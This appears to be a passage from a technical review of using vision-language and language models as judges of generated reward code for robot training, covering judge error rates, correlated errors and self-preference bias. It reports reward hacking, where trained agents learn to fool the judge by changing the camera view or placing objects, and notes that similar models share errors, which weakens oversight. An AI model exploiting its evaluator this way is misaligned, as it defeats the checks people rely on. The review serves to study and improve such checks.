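Two years earlier, Narin (2024) had added video to Eureka's loop in a workshop paper, *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models*. GPT-4V received the usual numerical summary plus up to 200 frames from a one-minute video of the best agent. It both interpreted the video and wrote the next reward functions, without a separate judge. The winning reward function was still the one with the best score on the fitness metric.

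Narin isolated the effect of video more directly than Lee and colleagues did. GPT-4V received the same reward code and numerical feedback in two conditions, once with the video and once without, and wrote 32 new reward functions in each. The tasks were to make a simulated ant and a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. The paper calls its results success rates, but they measure forward movement:

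| Test | Ant, with images or video | Ant, Eureka | Humanoid, with images or video | Humanoid, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rounds of eight rewards | 7.27 | 3.68 | 5.26 | 4.21 |
| Video added to the same feedback | 6.13 | 3.38 | 5.42 | 4.81 |
| Image of the agent, first round only | 6.38 | 1.76 | 3.17 | 5.33 |

Video helped in both tests that included it, but luck may explain some of the differences. Eureka's humanoid reached 5.33 after one round of 32 reward functions and 4.21 after five rounds of eight, even though the five-round search used feedback. Narin retrained each winning reward function with five seeds, which averages out luck in training but not luck in what GPT-4V wrote.

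Narin, whose listed affiliation is a high school, presents the work as a proof of concept. All of it ran on one small graphics card, with about $40 of calls to GPT-4V. Narin suggests that video could help identify agents that exploit their reward, but the experiments don't test this because their metric measures only forward movement, not how well the agent runs.

The more recent *Prompt-to-Policy* (Chung, Ha and colleagues, 2026) offers open-source software for automating reward design. Lee and colleagues describe it as concurrent work in which agents with specialised roles revise the reward and a VLM judges the rollouts. The software supports models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and models that users run themselves.

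*VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic et al., 2025) splits the work among three smaller open models. Qwen2.5-Coder writes the reward code. Llama 3.2 Vision, the critic, advises the coder before the first draft and after training. If an agent doesn't succeed often enough, Qwen2.5-VL or a person can watch a video of it and describe its behaviour to the critic. The coder never receives the video, so any detail missing from both the description and the training statistics cannot influence the next draft.

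VIRAL also accepts pictures as instructions. A user can draw a red path on an image of a simulated lunar lander and ask the agent to land along it. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues note that the success test for this task may check only the landing. An agent could then pass the test without following the path.

In the lander experiment with video feedback, success meant landing safely between two poles. Reward functions revised with the video model's feedback had success rates 18.33% better on average, over ten runs with 100 tests after each. The comparison seems to be between first drafts and drafts revised once, so some of the gain could come from the second attempt itself. A fairer control would let the coder revise its draft using only the training statistics. The success test measured where the lander came down, so the experiment does not show whether video helps an agent follow instructions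 about how to do a task.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues asked people to rate agents' behaviour. Twenty-five annotators gave 1,777 ratings to 120 videos from four environments, scoring from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the agent had followed the instruction. The aim was to compare instructions given as text, images or both, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the feedback loop improved anything.

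The results varied widely. With image instructions alone, the average rating was 2.14, but the best video for a highway-driving task averaged 4.44. A judge that could reliably find the best of these agents would be useful even if its criticism never improved the code. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues could test this with their existing data by having their video model rate the same 120 videos and comparing its ratings with the annotators'.

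## Measuring how often the judge is right

The simplest measure of a judge is how often it agrees with a group of people who rated the same videos, which is the figure the Gran Turismo researchers gave for their VLM. But a judge can make two kinds of mistake, with different consequences. If it passes a faulty reward function, an agent will train on the fault. The share of faulty reward functions it passes is the *miss rate*. If it flags a sound one, the generator revises it unnecessarily. The share of sound reward functions it flags is the *false-alarm rate*.

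Suppose a generator writes 100 reward functions and 20 of them are faulty. The judge catches 70% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The judge is right about 82 of the 100 reward functions, but a judge that passed everything unread would be right about 80. The judge flags 26, and only 14 of those flags are correct. Six of the 74 reward functions it passes are faulty, so the check cuts the share of faulty ones from 20% to about 8%, but it also causes 12 needless revisions.

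These results depend on how many of the reward functions were faulty to begin with. If 60 of the 100 were faulty, as might happen with first drafts, the same judge would pass 18 faulty reward functions and 34 sound ones. About 35% of the ones it passed would be faulty, although its two error rates hadn't changed.

*Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging the share of faulty cases the judge catches and the share of sound cases it passes. It is 77.5% in both versions of the example, and a judge that always gives the same answer gets 50%. Balanced accuracy still treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a designer also needs the two separate rates.

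### A critic that objected to almost everything

In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, as of January 2024, on videos of undesirable behaviour that still reaches the goal, such as dripping sauce on the counter while moving a spoon. In most of the videos a person operates a grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. Each of the 114 test cases includes a faulty video and a satisfactory one.

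GPT-4V flagged 93% of the faulty videos, but it also flagged 94% of the satisfactory ones, nearly always for something that hadn't happened. Its balanced accuracy was therefore just under 50%. A judge with these error rates would flag about 94 of the 100 reward functions above, and the few it passed would be no more likely to be sound than the rest.

Some correct verdicts came with wrong reasons. In the faulty videos, GPT-4V identified 69% of the faults the researchers had listed, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. In a system like RDA, which sends the criticism back to the generator, a correct verdict with an invented reason can still lead to a bad revision.

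GPT-4V did much better at comparing videos. When shown a faulty and a satisfactory video together, it picked the satisfactory one 96% of the time. But when both were faulty or both satisfactory, it described a difference that wasn't there and ranked one above the other. Its comparisons could help choose the better of two agents, but not determine whether either was acceptable.

The main weakness was in recognizing what happened in the videos. When GPT-4 received a person's written description of each faulty video instead of the video itself, it located and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases, although the descriptions had already picked out the relevant events. In another test, people told GPT-4V which events in its criticisms had not occurred. False alarms fell to 2%, but misses rose to 22% because GPT-4V tended to drop partly wrong criticisms instead of correcting them.

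### Newer judges

In most tests of newer models, the judge answers an easier question, whether the robot completed the task. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper about generating robot videos, also tested GPT-5 on 100 real clips. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained an open VLM as a judge and compared it with commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra.

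| Judge | Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 real clips in *OSCAR* | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 13 | Average over the sources in FailBench | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 268 runs of one type of robot arm, from Chen | 93% |
| RoboJev-27B | The same 268 runs | 95% |
| RoboJev-27B | 459 runs from unfamiliar laboratories and robots | 78% |

RoboJev-27B did well on the robot arm it had trained on and much worse on unfamiliar runs. Its base model scored 79% on those runs, so the extra training on robot videos had not helped there. A designer therefore can't assume that a published accuracy figure will hold for a different robot.

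The same judge can also do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate progress in 2,831 videos of real robots from 1 to 5, and measured the average distance between each rating and the correct one. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, came first with an average error of 0.67, and Gemini 3 Flash came twelfth with 0.92. On FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash did better, scoring 77% to RoboReward 8B's 62%. GPT-5's average error in *RoboReward* was 0.81, but it ranged from 0.21 to 1.37 depending on which laboratory's videos it rated.

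The way Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues built their benchmark may also have affected the ranking. GPT-5 mini screened the examples and discarded any whose label it judged wrong, and people then checked the rest. GPT-5 mini came second, ahead of the larger GPT-5, perhaps partly because the screening had removed the examples it was most likely to get wrong.

Navasardyan and colleagues found that accuracy depended mostly on the evidence a judge needed. Judges were reliable when they could judge success by which object had moved, but close to chance when success depended on physical contact. No judge exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact. Judges may therefore be unreliable on instructions like "maintain contact with the package", although two hands on a large box should be easier to see than a peg in a hole.

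When the evidence was ambiguous, the FailBench judges tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, a tendency that leads to missed faults. In *OSCAR*, GPT-5 made the opposite mistake more often, recognising 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. It was prompted to report success only if the robot had fully completed the task, which may explain why it missed so many successes. The test included only 50 failures, so the observed miss rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 22%.

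The person labelling the 200 public videos in Chen's study found 65 of them ambiguous. Accuracy was measured only on the other 135, where RoboJev-27B, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus all scored between 92% and 95%. A judge in real use will also receive ambiguous videos, so it needs the option of answering that it can't tell.

### Images, cameras and prompts

Chen's results give some idea of how many images a judge needs. The scores are AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. On unfamiliar robots, RoboJev-27B scored 0.89 with ten images from the main camera and the last image from any other cameras, but 0.78 with the final image alone. The model it was built from scored 0.88 with four images and 0.90 with ten, although the wording of the prompt also changed.

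RDA's judge received 20 images per query, which is probably too few to check how a robot did a task. Spread over a run of 500 steps, the images would be about 26 steps apart, so a robot could take its hands off the package and put them back between two images.

The judge's accuracy also depends on the view. Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the images to the area that decided the outcome, which raised the best judge's balanced accuracy by just over 2 percentage points. More reasoning didn't raise accuracy, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than correct ones. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues used videos from many camera positions, but the robots and tasks also varied, so their results can't isolate the effect of camera position.

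A judge can give wrong answers even when the prompt is sensible. Guan and colleagues told GPT-4V that a video might contain no undesirable behaviour and included an example of that answer, yet the model criticised nearly every video. The designer should measure the judge's error rates with the exact prompt, camera and number of images that the real check will use.

### Agents that exploit the judge

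Error rates measured on a fixed set of videos may not hold once an agent trains on the judge's verdicts, because training favours whatever behaviour the judge overrates. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks with a VLM's estimate of progress as the only reward. Starting from random actions, the robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on only 7 tasks when GPT-5 supplied the reward and on 5 when Gemini did.

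Schroeder and colleagues compared how far each VLM believed a robot had progressed with how far it really had. In many failures with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the estimate was high while true success stayed near zero. The researchers also reviewed failed runs by hand and gave each a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | SOLE-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reported a success that had not happened | 42% | 38% | 9% |
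| Judge relied on a promising appearance, such as a gripper near a handle | 18% | 20% | 15% |
| Judge missed a brief contact or change | 14% | 17% | 34% |
| Judge could not see the object's state clearly | 11% | 13% | 29% |
| Other | 15% | 12% | 13% |

These shares of failures show which mistakes the agents ran into, but not how often the judges were wrong overall. A VLM might interpret a gripper blocking the view of an object as the robot lifting it, and the robots learned to position the camera or the objects to cause such mistakes. A camera on a robot's wrist moves with the arm, so an agent can change the judge's view by moving the arm. A fixed camera prevents the agent from changing the view this way.

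Robots learning from the rewards given by SOLE-R1, a VLM trained for this purpose, reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks. Its training videos included both successful and failed attempts. When the researchers left out the realistic failures, robots exploited the model more often. The full model usually detected failures, but sometimes gave too little reward for the robot to learn anything.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues saw similar mistakes on a real robot arm. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM trained for robotics, gave the top score to a run in which the drawer stayed shut. In its description of the video, the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. Before training, the robot opened the drawer in 10% of trials. This rose to 45% after training on this VLM's ratings, 80% with RoboReward 8B's ratings and 90% with a person's verdicts. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

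### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the highest-rated candidate also favours the judge's errors, though less strongly than training on its verdicts does. Suppose several reward functions are equally good, and the judge's score for each is its true value plus random noise. The winner is then just the candidate with the luckiest error. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winner's score is too high by the following amounts on average:

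| Number of candidates | Average excess | Winner's score if the true value is 0.60 and σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 0.74 |
| 40 | 2.16σ | 0.82 |

A search over 40 candidates could thus report an improvement from 0.60 to 0.82 without having improved anything.

Candidates usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, the expected real share of the lead over the average candidate is

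τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When the candidates' true scores vary as much as the noise does, we should expect half of the winner's measured lead over the average to be real. A winner that scores 0.20 above the average would then be about 0.10 better than the average candidate.

The designer can correct for this by recording new rollouts of the winner and reporting only the judge's scores for those. Averaging several scores for each candidate also helps, since averaging four independent scores halves the noise. Neither method removes errors the judge makes consistently.

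Repeated reviews can similarly make the miss rate of the whole procedure much higher than that of a single review. Suppose the generator keeps rewriting a rejected reward function without fixing the fault, and the judge has a 30% chance of missing it at each review, independently of the others. The faulty code then has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of passing at least once in three reviews, and an 83% chance in five.

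### Planting known faults

A designer can measure a judge's error rates directly by giving it cases where the answer is known. For reward code, the designer takes functions that have already trained good agents and puts one fault into some of them, such as a reversed sign, swapped weights, or a contact term that one hand can satisfy when the task needs two. The judge reviews the altered and unaltered functions in random order, without being told how many are faulty. The miss rate for each kind of fault is the share of functions with that fault that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered functions it rejects. The designer should also check the judge's reasons, since it may reject an altered function for some reason other than the planted fault.

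Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues created failures from successful videos in two ways, either of which could be used to test a video judge. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction was to put it on a shelf. The second cuts the video off before the robot finishes. To test whether the judge can assess how a robot does a task, a designer could pair a video of a throw with an instruction to push.

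A judge that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 30 independent trials is (1 − m)³⁰, which falls to 5% at m = 0.095. So 30 trials without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A single miss in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15%.

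The formula holds only if the trials are independent. Asking about the same video 30 times, or planting the same reversed sign in 30 nearly identical functions, provides much less evidence than 30 independent trials. The same problem affects a judge that watches several rollouts of one agent. If it misses a throw 30% of the time at random, it will miss all three throws in three rollouts only 2.7% of the time. But if it misses them because the camera can't see the robot's hands, watching three rollouts is no better than watching one.

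The limit also applies only to the kinds of fault in the test. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that constructed failures can leave traces that make them easier to recognise, while natural failures, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole, are often less obvious. For this reason, three-quarters of the failures in FailBench are natural.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a smaller version of their judge with and without constructed failures. Including these failures reduced its average error on the whole benchmark from 1.45 to 0.85, but made almost no difference on the part with ordinary robot runs rated by people, where the error was 0.80 without them and 0.81 with them. Good results on planted faults could likewise be a poor guide to how well a judge detects the faults a generator makes by itself, so the test should also include real mistakes from earlier projects.

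With both rates in hand, the designer can estimate how common faults are in a new batch. If the judge flags a share f of the batch, catches a share c of faulty functions and has a false-alarm rate a, the estimated share of faulty functions is

(f − a) / (c − a).

In the example at the start of this section, the estimate is (0.26 − 0.15)/(0.70 − 0.15), or 20%. It becomes unreliable when c and a are close together, and it assumes that the judge catches the new faults as often as the planted ones.

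### Training that tolerates wrong verdicts

Research on language models suggests that a judge's mistakes sometimes do little harm. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. During training, another language model, the verifier, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and its verdicts determined the reward. Three leading models then graded the trained models' answers to new questions.

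Two choices of inexpensive verifier produced results averaging only 1 to 3 points (on a 100-point scale) below those of the best verifier tested. They cost about 99% less than the leading models used for the final grading. Closer agreement with those leading models didn't always lead to better training results. Qwen3 8B scored 46 on one set of medical questions after training with Grok 4.20 as its verifier, but 37 after training with GPT oss 20B, a smaller model that agreed more closely with the leading models.

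This tolerance had limits. The verifier that agreed least with the graders left the smallest trained model well below its starting level. Qwen3 8B also ended up worse than it started when it served as its own verifier, although it agreed with the graders about as well as one of the most successful verifiers did.

Random errors in the verdicts weaken the reward signal, much as they shrink the trajectory alignment coefficient. If a verifier passes a bad answer with probability m and rejects a good one with probability a, the expected difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one shrinks from 1 to

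1 − m − a.

With m = 0.30 and a = 0.15, the difference is 0.55, so good answers still get more reward on average than bad ones. With GPT-4V's error rates in the test of undesirable behaviour, the difference is about zero, and collecting more verdicts would not help. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which random errors in up to 20% of verdicts on computer programs lowered the final score by only about 1 point.

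A full training run in the study involved nearly 100,000 answers. A judge that checks reward code may give only one verdict per reward function, and if it passes a faulty function, the agent trains on that reward at every step. The tolerance for error therefore applies better to methods that combine many verdicts, such as training a reward model on preference labels or calculating a trajectory alignment coefficient.

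Even there, it applies mainly to random errors. The robots in Schroeder and colleagues' experiments exploited their verifiers, but Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test whether models could do this. Plesner and colleagues also studied only written answers, one family of trained models and one training method, and did not repeat runs in a way that would separate the verifier's effect from luck.

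For robots, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a judge's accuracy on recorded runs and the success of robots trained on its ratings in simulation. They compared an untrained model with versions of it at different stages of training, so the judges ranged from poor to good. Plesner and colleagues compared different models, most of them already fairly capable. Both results are consistent with accuracy figures being useful for ruling out a bad judge but less dependable for choosing between two good ones.

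## When the generator and the judge make the same mistakes

A designer can measure how often a judge misses faults on average by planting faults in reward code. But the judge may miss far more of the faults made by the particular generator it has to check in use. If a model overlooks the word "both" in an instruction and writes a contact term that one hand can satisfy, a judge from the same model family may overlook the word too.

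Suppose a designer has 100 tasks, each with one trap of this kind. The generator falls into 20 of the traps. The designer then plants the matching fault in the reward code for all 100 tasks, and the judge misses 30 of them. The generator's error rate is p = 0.2 and the judge's miss rate is q = 0.3. The share of tasks on which both go wrong is

P(both err) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where r is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if the judge tends to miss faults on the same tasks where the generator makes them.

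If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 6% of the tasks, so the judge misses 6 of the generator's 20 faults, or 30%. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.5, both are wrong on about 15% of the tasks, and the judge misses about 76% of the generator's faults. In both cases, the judge misses 30 of 100 planted faults.

The next table also assumes that the judge wrongly rejects 15% of sound reward functions, as in the previous section's example:

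| Correlation r | Generator's faults that the judge misses | Faulty share of the approved reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 18% |
| 0.76 | 100% | 23% |

Without a judge, 20% of the reward functions would be faulty, so at r = 0.5 the check achieves very little. The last row shows the highest correlation possible with these error rates. At that correlation, the judge approves every faulty function and still rejects some sound ones, so a larger share of the approved functions is faulty than without the judge.

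Even a weak correlation matters when the generator rarely makes mistakes. With r = 0.2, the judge misses 48% of the faults of a generator that falls into 20 traps per 100 tasks, but 70% of the faults of one that falls into 5. The better generator still leaves fewer undetected faults (3.5 per 100 tasks, compared with 9.7), but the judge contributes less to that result.

### Where shared mistakes come from

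The generator and the judge may misread the instruction in the same way. The short instruction for the humanoid's package task requires the robot to "maintain contact" with the package. If the generator interprets this as contact with any part of the body, it may write a reward that the robot can earn by leaning on the box. A judge with the same interpretation will approve.

In Lee and colleagues' RDA, both the reward code and the judge's scores follow GPT-5's list of subtasks, so both depend on the same reading of the instruction. The judge also receives the original instruction, so it could detect a clause that the list omits. But the revision step must keep the number of subtasks the same, so an omitted clause can't get its own subtask later.

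A shared weakness in perception matters most when the generator also works from images. In Venuto and colleagues' *Code as Reward*, GPT-4 writes programs that check from an image whether a step is complete. If a model mistakes a gripper in front of a cup for one holding it, it may write a program that accepts such an image. If the same model also judges the trained robot, it may make the same mistake again.

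Using a different model as the judge may not prevent shared mistakes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents examples in which three independently trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer about an altered image. The models had different image encoders, the parts that turn a picture into numbers. Each encoder had registered the altered part of the image, but the models didn't use that visual evidence in their answers. These examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

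The judge can also repeat a mistake in the evidence it receives. RDA's judge reads the reward's logged values, so if a "hand contact" component measures distance instead, the judge may report firm contact when the hands only hover near the box. A misleading comment, such as the one describing Eureka's inverted penalty, can have the same effect.

Giving the judge images may not correct these shared mistakes. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) cites research in which models that take both images and text relied too heavily on the text. It connects this reliance to judges that put too much weight on how informative an answer is. A detailed log could therefore outweigh a blurry image that contradicts it.

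Choosing a judge from a different model family doesn't fix misleading evidence. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, the generator sees a list of variables with their names, data types and comments, but not the simulator's code. The researchers acknowledge that they put effort into naming and commenting the variables properly. If a comment had wrongly described the time a car spends off the track as time on it, the generator could have put the wrong sign on a penalty. Any judge relying on the same comment could have misread the data too.

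### How often models make the same errors

The experiments on reward code described so far don't measure r. The nearest figures come from models answering questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

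When two models both answered a question wrong, coming from the same company raised their rate of giving the same wrong answer by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where the rate was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A designer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one from another company can therefore expect fewer errors, but the remaining ones may still resemble the generator's.

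Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with their own. This task is closer to a judge's work because it involves weighing evidence against a description. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65 even for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because a mistake in those ratings counts as an error for every model.

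These agreement rates on multiple-choice questions don't give a value for r, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) reports correlations for 17 VLMs from eight families answering questions about still images. On a benchmark of 20,001 questions, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.

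If these values applied to the example with 100 tasks, a judge from the generator's family would miss about 91% of the generator's faults. A judge from another family would miss fewer, but still about 79%.

The real figures for reward code could be much lower. Bugaud's models were all doing the same job, while a generator writes code and a judge reviews it. Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can also raise the correlation between every pair of models. The highest possible r also depends on the error rates. For a generator that falls into only 5 of the 100 traps, r can't exceed about 0.35, so neither of Bugaud's values could apply.

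### Stronger models and similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. A fair measure of similarity has to allow for this. One such measure, called error consistency, is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would have c_exp = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If c_obs is 0.91, k is 0.5. When the two models are equally accurate, as here, k is the same as r.

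Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used the measure to compare models from different developers within each group. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

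Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Goel and colleagues suggest that the trend could make panels of model judges less independent and increase the risk of failures that no model detects. The models in these studies are much weaker than the best current ones, so the trend may have continued or stopped since.

### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also tested whether judges are more lenient towards models like themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used separate multiple-choice tests to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

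Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71% of the questions correctly and that a large Llama model had answered 67% correctly. But in the multiple-choice test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model scored 41%. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They note that their results don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

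Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, so a wrong answer counted as correct when both models chose it. This made models weaker than the judge look more accurate than they were, especially those from the judge's own company. It also made stronger models look less accurate, because they lost marks when they were right and the judge was wrong. Similarly, a judge that checks reward code against its own idea of a good solution could approve a mistake it shares with the generator and reject a useful term it wouldn't have thought of.

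In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges favor written answers from their own model family. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers mixes the judge's bias with the quality of the answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge had none, but Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

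Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Judges tended to favor text to which they gave a high probability word by word, and when Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, their estimate of the family effect fell by 61%. The order of the answers was a larger problem, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of the pairs.

Models that work with images have similar preferences. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images, then score their own and one another's captions. All 12 favoured their own, even after adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall. Models within some families, such as LLaVA, also seemed to favour one another's captions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unusually high score to one of its own captions that contained an invented detail.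 It may have preferred its own wording, or it may have misperceived the image in the same way both when writing the caption and when judging it.

The effect on a reward check depends on how the designer uses the judge. In most of the systems described so far, one generator writes all the candidates in a round, so adding 7 points to every score wouldn't change which candidate wins, but it could lift a faulty one above a pass mark. A preference for predictable text could also lead the judge to favour the most conventional candidate. A judge that sees only video can't be swayed by generated code or comments, but it could still interpret the instruction the same way the generator did.

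### Checking solutions from the same family

Favouring a related model's answers is a different problem from missing that model's mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested the second problem more directly. They had 37 models solve nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku, logic and general knowledge, and then judge whether their own solutions and those of other models were correct.

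Lu and colleagues measure the benefit as *verifier gain*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In the example with 100 tasks, 80% of the reward functions are sound before the check. With independent errors, about 92% of those the judge approves are sound, a gain of 12 percentage points. With r = 0.5, about 82% are sound, a gain of only 2 points.

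For the strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain was largest when the verifier came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family and minimal when a model checked its own solutions. Verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. Family is therefore only a rough guide to how similar two models are.

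Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models. Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for why Qwen3 and DeepSeek gain so little from checking their own solutions. These models may already check their work while solving, which would leave little for a second check to add. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

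The same may apply to reward code written by a reasoning model, such as the GPT-5 version that Lee and colleagues used. The model may fix many of the simple faults before anyone sees the code, leaving those it found hard to notice. A second review by the same model could then achieve little, even though the model reviews other people's code well.

### Knowing about a fault without correcting it

A model sometimes leaves a mistake in its own work that it could recognise elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to an error in their own output and to the same error from an outside source. It calls the difference a blind spot and measured it at 64.5% on average. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the test covered 14 open models without special training in reasoning.

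The models used more correction words when an error came from outside than when it was their own, 179.5% more on one set of mathematics problems and 73.6% more on another. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after one of their own errors led some models to correct it, so the models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it.

This result suggests that a generator reviewing its reward code in the same conversation may leave in a fault that it could have caught, and that another copy of the model may do better if it receives the code as someone else's work. *Cross-Context Review* proposes a fresh session for this reason but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A fresh session can't supply missing knowledge, however. If a model wrongly treats a simulator's second coordinate as height, a new copy will probably do the same.

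An earlier survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works when a model has reliable feedback from outside. Reward design fits this pattern. In Song and colleagues' experiments, most of GPT-4's first drafts failed, but its revisions worked on every task. The same model wrote both versions, but when it revised, it had the results of training a policy with the first draft.

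### Why a related judge can still catch faults

Recognising a fault can be easier than avoiding it. The generator has to choose every variable, formula and weight at once, while a judge can examine one line at a time. To catch Eureka's inverted penalty, the judge only has to calculate the penalty at two speeds and find that the higher speed gets the smaller penalty.

Lu and colleagues found that verification brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic and school mathematics than on questions of fact. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but to check a fact, a verifier needs roughly the same knowledge as the model that answered.

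Reward code contains both kinds of problem. A reversed sign, a division by zero or swapped weights resemble the Sudoku case, because a judge can check them by calculation. Whether Minecraft calls a block "magma" or "lava" is a matter of fact, so a judge from the same model family as the generator may make the same wrong assumption unless the designer gives the judge the game's list of names. Lu and colleagues did not test reward code, so this comparison goes beyond their results.

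Video also gives the judge evidence that the generator didn't have, even if the two are the same model. When the generator writes a reward for pushing a package, it may not realise that the robot can earn more by throwing it. The judge can see the throw in the video, so it doesn't have to predict it.

Lee and colleagues' results support this argument. GPT-5 was both the generator and the judge, yet adding the analysis of rollouts more than doubled the alignment score, so the judge can't have shared all of the generator's mistakes. But the alignment scores came from another OpenAI model, which might overlook the same kinds of bad behaviour as GPT-5.

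In the Gran Turismo study, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts 74% of the time when judging agents trained with GPT-4o's rewards. Unlike a test with planted faults, this comparison evaluates a judge on the actual output of a generator from the same company.

The generated rewards were almost identical apart from their weights, so all five agents in a round could have had the same fault. The experts and the VLM might then agree perfectly about which agent was best even if the VLM missed that fault. The human comments could have helped catch it, because they described a single agent's driving. Far fewer final agents stayed within the limits when a language model replaced the person who wrote the comments. But that model had been instructed not to criticise the driving, which could explain the drop without the VLM and the reward generator missing the same faults.

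None of the experiments on generated rewards described so far compares a judge from the generator's model family with one from another family on the same reward functions. The evidence that family matters comes from exam questions, captions and written answers, and the size of the effect for reward code is uncertain.

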